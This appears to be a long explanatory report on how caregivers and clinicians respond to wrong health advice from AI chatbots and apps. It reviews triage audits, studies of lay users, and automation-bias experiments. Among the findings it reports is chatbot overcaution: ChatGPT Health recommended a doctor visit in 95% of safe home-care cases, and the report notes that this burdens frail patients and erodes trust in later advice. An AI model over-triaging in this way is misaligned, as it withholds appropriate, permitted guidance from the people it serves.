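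A model's answer can get worse when the user adds information. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the model was right at first, then added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. A British user can easily spot that an Australian emergency number is wrong, but it is harder to spot that a painkiller doesn't suit someone's kidneys.

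#### How often chatbots are wrong

Audits of chatbot answers report very different error rates, mainly because they use different questions. In one widely reported audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

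The audit is better evidence of how chatbots respond to loaded questions, and it does not show that half of all chatbot health advice is bad. Its questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all of which attract misinformation, and Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* reported that the researchers designed them to push the chatbots towards misleading advice. The models are also more than a year and a half old. In an example from a second report by HealthDay (2026), chatbots often told people who asked about alternatives to chemotherapy that the alternatives were unproven, but then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. A daughter who asks for a "natural" anti-inflammatory could get the same mixture of caution and encouragement.

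The test of ChatGPT Health received even more attention. The headline result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The supplement published by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that this figure represents 33 of 64 responses about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged 17% of the time.

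Among cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too urgent in 25% of responses and not urgent enough in 9%. When a patient could safely have stayed at home and the prompt contained no test results or vital signs, it recommended seeing a doctor 95% of the time. Most caregivers' questions would also lack test results. Unnecessary caution is usually less dangerous than a missed emergency, but it has drawbacks, especially for a confused or frail person who finds a clinic visit exhausting. It may also lead a family to ignore later advice.

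Some of these results may already be out of date. The researchers ran the test on 9–11 January 2026, just after the product's launch, and OpenAI has since released newer models. In Pulse Today, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

### What the system displays

OpenAI's objection has some merit because the test allowed only one kind of answer. Every prompt required an explanation of at most 150 words, a single letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question, and such a question might have saved the father's kidneys.

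In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format affected the results. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six early-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and no lay people took part. On the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter.

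The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look more alarming than they were. Every answer counted as a miss was scored C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored all the free-text answers and had to reduce this plan to a single letter. A physician who reviewed two of the answers to these vignettes considered both safe.

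The same researchers found the opposite effect in a separate experiment. In their own version of the asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it all 25 times when it could answer freely. The format can make a model look either more or less safe. The researchers acknowledge they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

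They are right that the 52% figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because it is based on two conditions. Their results are less reassuring about what happens at home. In about 60% of all the free-text answers, the decision to seek more urgent care depended on something the model had not been told, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. These replies are sensible, but the reader has to supply the missing information. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is useful only to someone who has test strips, knows how to use them and can get the patient to cooperate.

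The answer about the knee may well contain such a condition. For example, it might recommend ibuprofen in the first line and end with a warning to avoid it in kidney disease. An auditor could fairly mark that answer as correct, but it protects the father only if his daughter reads to the end, knows he has kidney disease and realises that the warning applies to him. The same medical information would be much safer if the chatbot asked about kidney disease before naming any drug.

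An answer can also contradict itself. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which ChatGPT Health's explanation included early warning signs of respiratory failure, but its recommendation was still to wait. A doctor might notice the mismatch, but a tired father looking for the recommendation about his son probably would not, because the answer also mentioned reassuring signs, such as speaking in full sentences.

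Displaying a confidence rating would not have helped caregivers much, because the ratings were nearly always high and so could not be used to tell good answers from bad ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its own triage decision. Almost 96% of the 1,665 ratings were high, and so were the ratings for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Some of the vignettes resemble a caregiver's question, because they were reports from another person about someone unlikely to start the conversation, for example because of severe confusion.

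### What the caregiver understands

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, accuracy dropped most after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. About two-thirds or more of conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but participants using an LLM named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

The models suggested wrong conditions as well as right ones, so participants' errors were not just failures to copy down the right answer. Conversations mentioned 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

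Some participants relied on poor clues. One explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and a third noticed that the model had misread kidney stone symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. Lay people can catch errors, but in this trial they did not do so reliably.

The control group, which did not use an LLM, had 1.76 times the LLM users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The trial did not establish why. One possible reason is that an NHS web page sets out a condition and its warning signs in one place, whereas a chat spreads several possibilities across messages and the reader has to sort them out.

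The daughter has to do the same kind of sorting. A typical answer about knee pain might mention rest, ice, gentle exercise, paracetamol, ibuprofen and an anti-inflammatory gel. All are common treatments, and she can't tell from the name that ibuprofen is the dangerous one for her father.

#### Whether lay people recognise wrong advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; later published in *NEJM AI*) tested more directly how lay people judge inaccurate advice. The researchers had GPT-3, an early LLM, also answer 150 questions that patients had sent to doctors on a telemedicine website. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. Lay people then judged a selection of the answers in three experiments with about 100 participants each.

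In the experiment that hid who had written each answer, participants judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Participants were about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as accurate AI advice (4.00) or doctors' advice (3.68). In another experiment, participants asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time, which is what chance would produce.

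This is good evidence that a lay reader cannot count on noticing an inaccurate answer, but it has limits. The "inaccurate" answers were not necessarily wrong, since an answer could fall into that group because three of the four physicians had answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The answers averaged only about 40 words, far shorter than a typical chatbot reply now. Participants imagined that they were the patient, could not ask follow-up questions and had no reason to look anything up. The study measured whether people spot a bad answer by reading it, not whether they would find the problem by checking it.

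Labeling the source did not make lay readers better at finding mistakes. In the third experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label increased their trust in accurate AI answers but not in inaccurate ones. Telling the daughter that a chatbot wrote the advice may make her more careful, but it won't show her what is wrong with it.

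In an earlier University of Kansas study, 116 parents read texts on topics such as infant sleep training and nutrition without knowing which came from ChatGPT and which from health care professionals. According to the university's account of the research, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information* (Lynch, 2024), the parents could not tell the difference in many cases. Where their ratings differed significantly, they rated ChatGPT's texts as more trustworthy, accurate and reliable.

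The Kansas study is unusual in having caregivers as participants, but it began just after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that ChatGPT could sound like an expert to parents, which helps explain why they might miss a wrong answer. However, a parent who rates a correct text as trustworthy has made no mistake, and the university's account does not describe any test of whether parents could spot an error.

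Parents do use some judgment, however. The first-time mothers interviewed for *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care* said they used ChatGPT mainly for routine questions and turned to professionals when something was serious, uncertain or medically complex. This rule is sensible for obvious emergencies, but it would fail in the kidney case because a sore knee looks routine. The daughter would learn that the question is complex only if someone told her that kidneys matter.

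### What the caregiver does

Someone who understands the answer still has to decide what to do. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants using an LLM chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Random guessing among the five options would have been right 20% of the time. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Poor communication was only part of the reason. Given the full vignette, the models chose the right disposition in just 56.3% of cases, so even a participant who told them everything and followed their advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place. Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often of the three models, in 99.2% of cases, but chose the right disposition least often, in 48.8%. A model can therefore identify what might be wrong with someone and still misjudge how soon they need to be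 seen.

#### How far the trial applies to caregivers now

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are several generations behind those available in October 2026. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with lay users and 2026 models. Newer models would probably choose the right disposition more often if they had the full case, and the frequent questions in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results suggest that they might also recover some of the facts that users leave out. It is harder to predict whether users would choose better among the models' suggestions, since that also depends on the users.

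Simulated patients and exam questions cannot replace tests with real people. Bean and colleagues also ran their study with an LLM playing the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and their results did not predict which vignettes real people would find hard. The models' scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting this. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching vignette right.

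The participants were also playing patients, not caregivers. In pilot studies, the researchers tried third-person vignettes, which would have been closer to a caregiver's position, but they switched to the second person for the main trial. Participants had all the facts on the page and felt no pain, fear or hurry. A caregiver at home has to gather the facts herself, which probably makes the first step harder. But a daughter who has looked after her father for years knows things that no vignette would include, and she has a stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25.

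Research has often left caregivers out. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* cites a review of 40 studies that applied LLMs to children's clinical records and similar text. None of the studies involved parents, caregivers or patients in designing or evaluating the system, even though parents describe the symptoms and carry out the instructions at home.

#### From intention to action

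None of these studies observed anyone treating a real patient. They measured intentions, by having participants choose an option on a screen or rate their willingness to follow advice, and more can go wrong afterwards. The daughter may understand "for a few days" and still give the tablets for two weeks because they seem to help. She may give her father a cold remedy without noticing that it also contains ibuprofen. If a care worker visits in the mornings, the daughter and the care worker may each give him a dose without knowing about the other's.

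Acting on the advice also gives the caregiver a last chance to stop. In the United States, the packaging of over-the-counter ibuprofen carries a warning that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor before using it. If the daughter reads the warning, she has evidence against the chatbot's advice, though she may still discount it, possibly because of automation bias. The mistake could also come to light if she buys the tablets from a pharmacist who asks what else her father takes.

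The mistake becomes harder to notice after the first dose. Kidney function can worsen for some time without obvious symptoms, while the knee may feel better. The daughter would see her father walking more easily and conclude that the advice was good. She might then ask the same chatbot about his other knee with more confidence.

### How errors differ for AI-selected advice

Suppose the father's clinic offers an app for arthritis instead. A doctor and a physiotherapist have written and approved 200 short messages for it, and an algorithm selects which one to send and when. After he records three sore days in a row, his daughter's phone shows a message suggesting ibuprofen with food before his walk. The message is well written and suits most people with a sore knee, but it is as dangerous for him as the chatbot's answer.

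This mistake happens when the app matches the message to the patient. The app may have no record of his kidney disease, or it may be using a form he filled in two years ago, before his diagnosis. Or the diagnosis may be on file, but nobody wrote a rule to stop this message from going to people who have it. The developers would need to correct the record in the first case and add a rule in the second, but the daughter cannot tell which is needed because she sees the same message either way.

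A message that was suitable when first sent can become unsuitable later. If the father had mild kidney disease and took no other medicines, a day or two of ibuprofen might have been acceptable in March. In April, a hospital doctor starts him on an ACE inhibitor. The app may still send him the same message in May if it hasn't received the hospital's record.

The algorithm may also be optimized for the wrong goal. Some systems learn from how people respond, and the easiest responses to measure are whether someone opened a message or tapped a button to say they had followed it. A message about a painkiller may score higher than one suggesting a blood test because it promises quick relief. The system would then send more painkiller messages, even though a doctor had approved every message it could choose from.

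A caregiver sees only the message that arrives, not the 199 others, the facts the algorithm used or the facts it lacked. If the best message for her father that day was a reminder to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers, and the app sent a different one, she wouldn't know. A chatbot might warn her if she asked whether ibuprofen is safe with his other conditions, but she can't ask an app that only sends messages.

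Clinical approval may even make the mistake harder to catch. A doctor approved the sentence without knowing who would receive it. If the app correctly states that doctors have approved all its advice, the caregiver may reasonably think a doctor considers ibuprofen safe for her father.

Selection errors, however, are easier to fix for everyone. A chatbot may word its advice differently each time, as it did for the two participants with the same headache, so correcting one answer does not ensure that the next will be right. In the arthritis app, every patient with kidney disease would receive the same message because of the same gap, so once one family reports it, the clinic can withdraw the message for all of them while it looks for the cause.

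A fixed set of messages also lets clinicians decide in advance who should not receive each one. For the ibuprofen message, the list would include people with kidney disease, stomach ulcers or heart failure, and people taking blood thinners. The list works only if the app's record of each patient is correct, so the daughter should check that her father's kidney disease and current medicines are in his profile before she relies on any of the app's messages.

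## Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that people reviewing AI advice do not always notice when it conflicts with other information and stop, although many plans for using AI safely in health care assume they will. For example, a daughter may read the kidney warning on an ibuprofen packet and still follow a chatbot's conflicting advice.

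Researchers have proposed several reasons why reviewers accept wrong suggestions. A suggestion may pull the reviewer's judgement towards it (anchoring), and checking it takes effort. She may think the system knows more than she does, or that somebody else shares the responsibility for getting the answer right. Well-written text may also make advice sound more certain than it is. All of these could be true at once. Experiments have tested anchoring, effort and trust in the system to some extent, but the effects of shared responsibility and fluent text are still mostly conjecture.

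### How researchers measure automation bias

A reviewer who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers need to know what she would have decided without the suggestion. They can ask for her judgement before and after she sees wrong advice, and count how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one. Or they can compare the accuracy of people who receive wrong advice with that of similar people who receive none.

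In an invented example, 100 parents read about a baby with laboured breathing who needs to see a doctor today. Before seeing any advice, 70 of them correctly choose to see a doctor today. A chatbot then tells all 100 to wait until Monday. Of those 70, 14 (20%) switch to waiting, while two of the 30 who were wrong switch to seeing a doctor today. Accuracy falls by 12 percentage points, from 70% to 58%.

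Many experiments compare wrong advice with right advice and have no unaided condition, which makes the harm from wrong advice look larger than it is. Suppose that in three groups of 100 similar parents, 70 chose the doctor without advice, 58 after wrong advice from the chatbot, and 85 after right advice. The gap between right and wrong advice would be 27 points, but only 12 of those points are harm from the wrong advice. The other 15 are the benefit of the right advice.

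The switching rate also depends on which parents the researchers count. The 14 parents who switched are 20% of those who were right at first, but only 14% of all parents.

People who give a first answer before seeing the advice may become attached to that answer, which could make them harder to mislead than a caregiver who reads the chatbot's reply before forming a view. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem, but it cannot show which individuals the advice misled.

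### The suggestion as an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a number or answer already seen. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI model's estimates on the screen. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

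On average, the experts' second estimates were about halfway between their first estimates and the AI's. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically revise to about 30%. This can change what happens to a patient, because a sample needs about 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing.

Moving halfway towards a second opinion is often sensible, and the experts were more accurate overall with the AI than without it. Worryingly, they also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, although not as far.

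Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to fix a mistake.

The 7% is hard to interpret. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong, so the share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some experts would probably have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look even without the advice.

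#### Time pressure

There were 19 of these errors with the countdown and 19 without it, but the experts relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

When wrong advice did mislead the experts, they also ended up further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points on average) than without it (19.4). That difference could be chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and they varied widely.

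Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies of time pressure had mixed results, with some finding that people relied less on automation when time was short. They also note that pathologists are usually rushed by their caseload rather than by a timer. A parent with a wheezing child at 2 a.m. faces a different kind of pressure, so the study is better evidence that time pressure can increase reliance than of how much it does so at home.

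### The effort of checking and correcting

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, reports a much larger experiment on effort. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Each participant judged ten suggestions. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right one.

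Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also more right ones, so their accuracy was no lower. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, and no different in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract emphasises the wrong figures that participants accepted, which makes the extra work sound more harmful than it was.

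Equal accuracy would be less reassuring in health care, because wrongly accepting advice to keep a baby at home can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

The typing made a suggestion harder to reject but no harder to check, and at home the effort of rejecting and the effort of checking can differ a great deal. A father may suspect at once that "wait until Monday" is wrong, but if he rejects it he has to wake the baby and drive an hour to hospital. If the chatbot had told him to go, the same drive would have been a reason to ignore it. Effort therefore pushes people towards the easier option, whether or not the AI recommends it, and the danger is greatest when the AI recommends that option wrongly.

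The difficulty of checking seems to have mattered more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to understand the emissions-counting rules to spot, even though the rules were on every screen. The study used only ten tables, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap.

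Caregivers probably face the same pattern. The daughter can compare a dose with the leaflet in the packet, but she needs medical knowledge to work out that a common painkiller doesn't suit her father. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers a similar hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more with finding cancers on scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly inspect the spot the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

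#### Whether people check more when they care

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) concludes that a lack of incentive to review advice properly may be a large cause of automation bias. It found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

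The experts also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. Beck and colleagues tested motivation more directly by offering half their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. This is weak evidence against motivation in general, because the sum was small and most people had no chance of winning it. The result does fit the low score on errors that required understanding the rules, since a bonus cannot give people knowledge they lack.

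Family caregivers are highly motivated but have limited medical knowledge. If automation bias comes mainly from carelessness, they should accept fewer wrong suggestions than online workers do. But a caregiver could check every line of a chatbot's answer and still accept wrong advice if the main cause is lack of knowledge.

### Trust in the system

A reviewer may defer to an AI system because she thinks it is more competent than she is. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were still more accurate overall.

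Scepticism does not always help. Beck and colleagues calculated accuracy on the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Someone who rejected everything from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten would score 10%. The researchers also measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so the sceptics may have differed from the enthusiasts in other ways.

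The system's early accuracy had surprisingly little effect on how well participants did later. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones, but the two groups did about equally well on the rest. Either participants judged each figure on its own or they already had firm opinions about AI.

Three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's mind. A caregiver might have had months of useful answers from a chatbot before the first dangerous one. Experience can also make reviewers less trusting. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, a senior radiologist observed that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software, which could make them distrust a new AI system.

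### Experience helps, but does not always protect

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

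| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The two less experienced groups did far worse, although all three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. An audit of only the cases where the AI was right would have missed this difference.

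Dratsch and colleagues did not test the doctors without AI suggestions, so the falls of 37 to 60 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. The system was also wrong far more often than AI products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway experienced doctors, but its figures cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in a hospital.

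A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

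Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 trainee radiologists. The trainees read 15 written cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. Junior trainees chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Senior trainees' overall accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

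The juniors did have some doubts. They typically rated their trust in the wrong estimates 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones. The seniors gave the wrong estimates a 1. Mild doubt was evidently not enough to make the juniors override the advice, just as it had not been for the students in Skitka's flying task.

The senior trainees may have resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists because errors were easier to see in the trainees' task. Their cases described the findings in words, so they did not have to find anything on an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Experience probably protects people best when it lets them form their own view of the case, and even experts can still accept an error that they find hard to see.

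### Shared responsibility and fluent text

People may check less carefully when they believe somebody else is also responsible, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The registration of a trial of doctors using OpenAI's GPT-4o, reproduced on MedPath, lists this among the possible causes, along with fatigue and cognitive offloading (letting a tool do part of one's thinking). The trial measured whether wrong advice misled the doctors and did not separate these causes.

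Skitka and Mosier found that two-person crews missed as much as people working alone. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could two people independently trusting the same display. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by telling half the reviewers that they alone will have to justify the decision, and seeing whether they catch more errors than the other half.

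Diffusion of responsibility is easy to imagine in home care. A daughter forwards a chatbot's answer to her father's care worker, who assumes she has checked it. The daughter assumes that a paid care worker would object if anything were wrong.

Fluent text is an equally plausible reason that reviewers accept wrong suggestions, but there is equally little direct evidence for it. NEJM Clinician uses the phrase "fluency trap" for plausible-sounding errors that mislead doctors. One participant in Bean and colleagues' study remarked on the AI's confidence, but that remark cannot show how much the wording influenced the decision. A proper test would give one group wrong advice in polished prose and another group the same advice in clumsy or hesitant prose.

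Automation bias does not require fluent prose. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists followed a bare category, and the trainees followed a percentage with a short interpretation. Fluent prose may still make the bias worse in a chatbot, where several correct, well-explained sentences often surround a wrong recommendation.

### Whether the problem is AI or wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026) reports the trial in that registration, which is the most direct test of how wrong LLM advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

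Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with planted errors in three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. Three physicians who did not know who had received the errors scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

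Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues emphasise the adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

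An adjusted difference is a statistical model's estimate of the gap between the groups if they were alike in other respects that affect the score. Because the adjustment widened the gap, the physicians who received errors probably had some advantage at the start, such as more experience, that hid part of the effect. With 22 people in each group, such an imbalance can easily arise by chance. The physicians who received errors scored lower with or without the adjustment, and the raw gap lies well inside the confidence interval.

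Neither figure shows the full effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations given to the error group were correct. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, the raw gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Some physicians also never consulted the model, so the planted errors could not have misled them. However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other group.

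*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias, but it does not show that the training was useless. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard.

#### The reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu

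In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that its results show the effect of wrong information from any source, not something particular to AI. A physician given the same wrong diagnosis by a respected colleague or a faulty textbook might have done just as badly. This is a sound criticism of the trial's design, because all the wrong advice in it came from an AI system.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong recommendation and vary only its stated source, telling one group that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from a colleague. A third group would get no advice. If the first two groups did equally badly compared with the third, the problem would be wrong advice, regardless of its source. If the AI group did worse than the colleague group, some of the harm would be automation bias in the strict sense.

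In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice written by human experts, and labelled some of the advice as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. The radiologists among them rated the advice as worse when it appeared to come from AI.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study with the same materials, complicates this. Physicians were more accurate overall when the advice was labeled as coming from AI, although they rated its quality about the same either way. The advice was correct, so their higher accuracy suggests that the label made them more willing to follow it. The label could do harm if it has the same effect on wrong advice.

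Labels may matter less when a reviewer rejects advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, seven when they were told the AI's role and six when it was concealed. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect of disclosure.

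The evidence so far mostly supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Wrong advice misleads doctors, and labelling it as AI advice changes the result less than one might expect. Gaube and colleagues changed the label, but they did not test other differences between a chatbot and a colleague. A chatbot answers at any hour, rarely indicates that a question is outside its competence, and can produce a page of reasons for a wrong conclusion in seconds.

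The reason reviewers accept wrong advice affects what might prevent the mistake. If they defer to AI because it is AI, reminding them that it can be wrong may help. But if they follow wrong advice from anyone when they cannot judge it themselves, a reminder does little, and they need an independent way to check the advice.

### Omission errors

The explanations above mostly concern commission errors. In an omission error, there is no suggestion to anchor on or confidently worded advice to believe. The reviewer misses something because she relied on the system to flag what needs attention.

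To measure omission errors, researchers need cases in which the system misses a problem and a baseline for how often people find the same problem without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Taib et al., 2026) reports an eye-tracking study that had both. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

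Much of this loss would go unnoticed in routine work. When a reader follows a false mark, there is a record of the AI's suggestion and the reader's acceptance, but when the AI marks nothing and the reader finds nothing, the case looks like any other normal mammogram. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so it shows that the effect can be large but can't be used to estimate how many cancers screening programmes miss because of it.

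When a radiologist and an AI miss the same cancer, the AI may have made the radiologist less careful, or the cancer may have been hard for anyone to see. In the double-reading study, radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Many of the missed cancers were small masses or subtle irregularities, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Researchers would need an unaided reading of the same cases to know how many the radiologists would have found without the AI.

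Caregivers can make omission errors with much simpler systems. Suppose a son relies on an app to remind him about his mother's medicines. The pharmacy adds a new tablet, but nobody enters it in the app, so he gets no reminder and misses it. Before he had the app, he would have read through the boxes each morning and noticed the new one. The same can happen if he asks a chatbot what to watch for after her operation and then watches only for what it lists.

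### Family caregivers

The experiments on anchoring, effort, experience and missed problems tested clinicians or online workers, so applying them to family caregivers takes some guesswork.

On questions about medicines, caregivers resemble the less experienced doctors. Few can judge independently whether a drug is safe, so a wrong answer would probably mislead many of them. They may be closer to the experts on questions about the person they look after. A chatbot might attribute a mother's sudden confusion to her dementia, while her son knows that she was following a crossword clue by clue yesterday. Unlike the less experienced doctors, he has his own grounds for rejecting the suggestion.

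Fatigue is a plausible cause because a tired person has less attention for checking. A caregiver who has been up three times in the night may accept the first answer that lets her go back to bed. None of these experiments varied how tired people were. The closest substitute for fatigue was the 10-second countdown, which increased reliance but not the number of errors.

Stress may make caregivers more likely to accept some wrong suggestions and less likely to accept others, depending on whether the advice is alarming or comforting. A frightened parent might accept any clear instruction, but fear might also make the parent distrust reassurance and call a doctor.

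Many caregivers also have no second opinion at hand. In a hospital, a pharmacist or a colleague may question a decision, but a husband caring for his wife at home may have only the chatbot. He could ask a neighbour, but if he shows her only the chatbot's answer, she can judge it by little more than how sensible it sounds. A second opinion is more likely to help if he describes his wife's condition before showing the answer.

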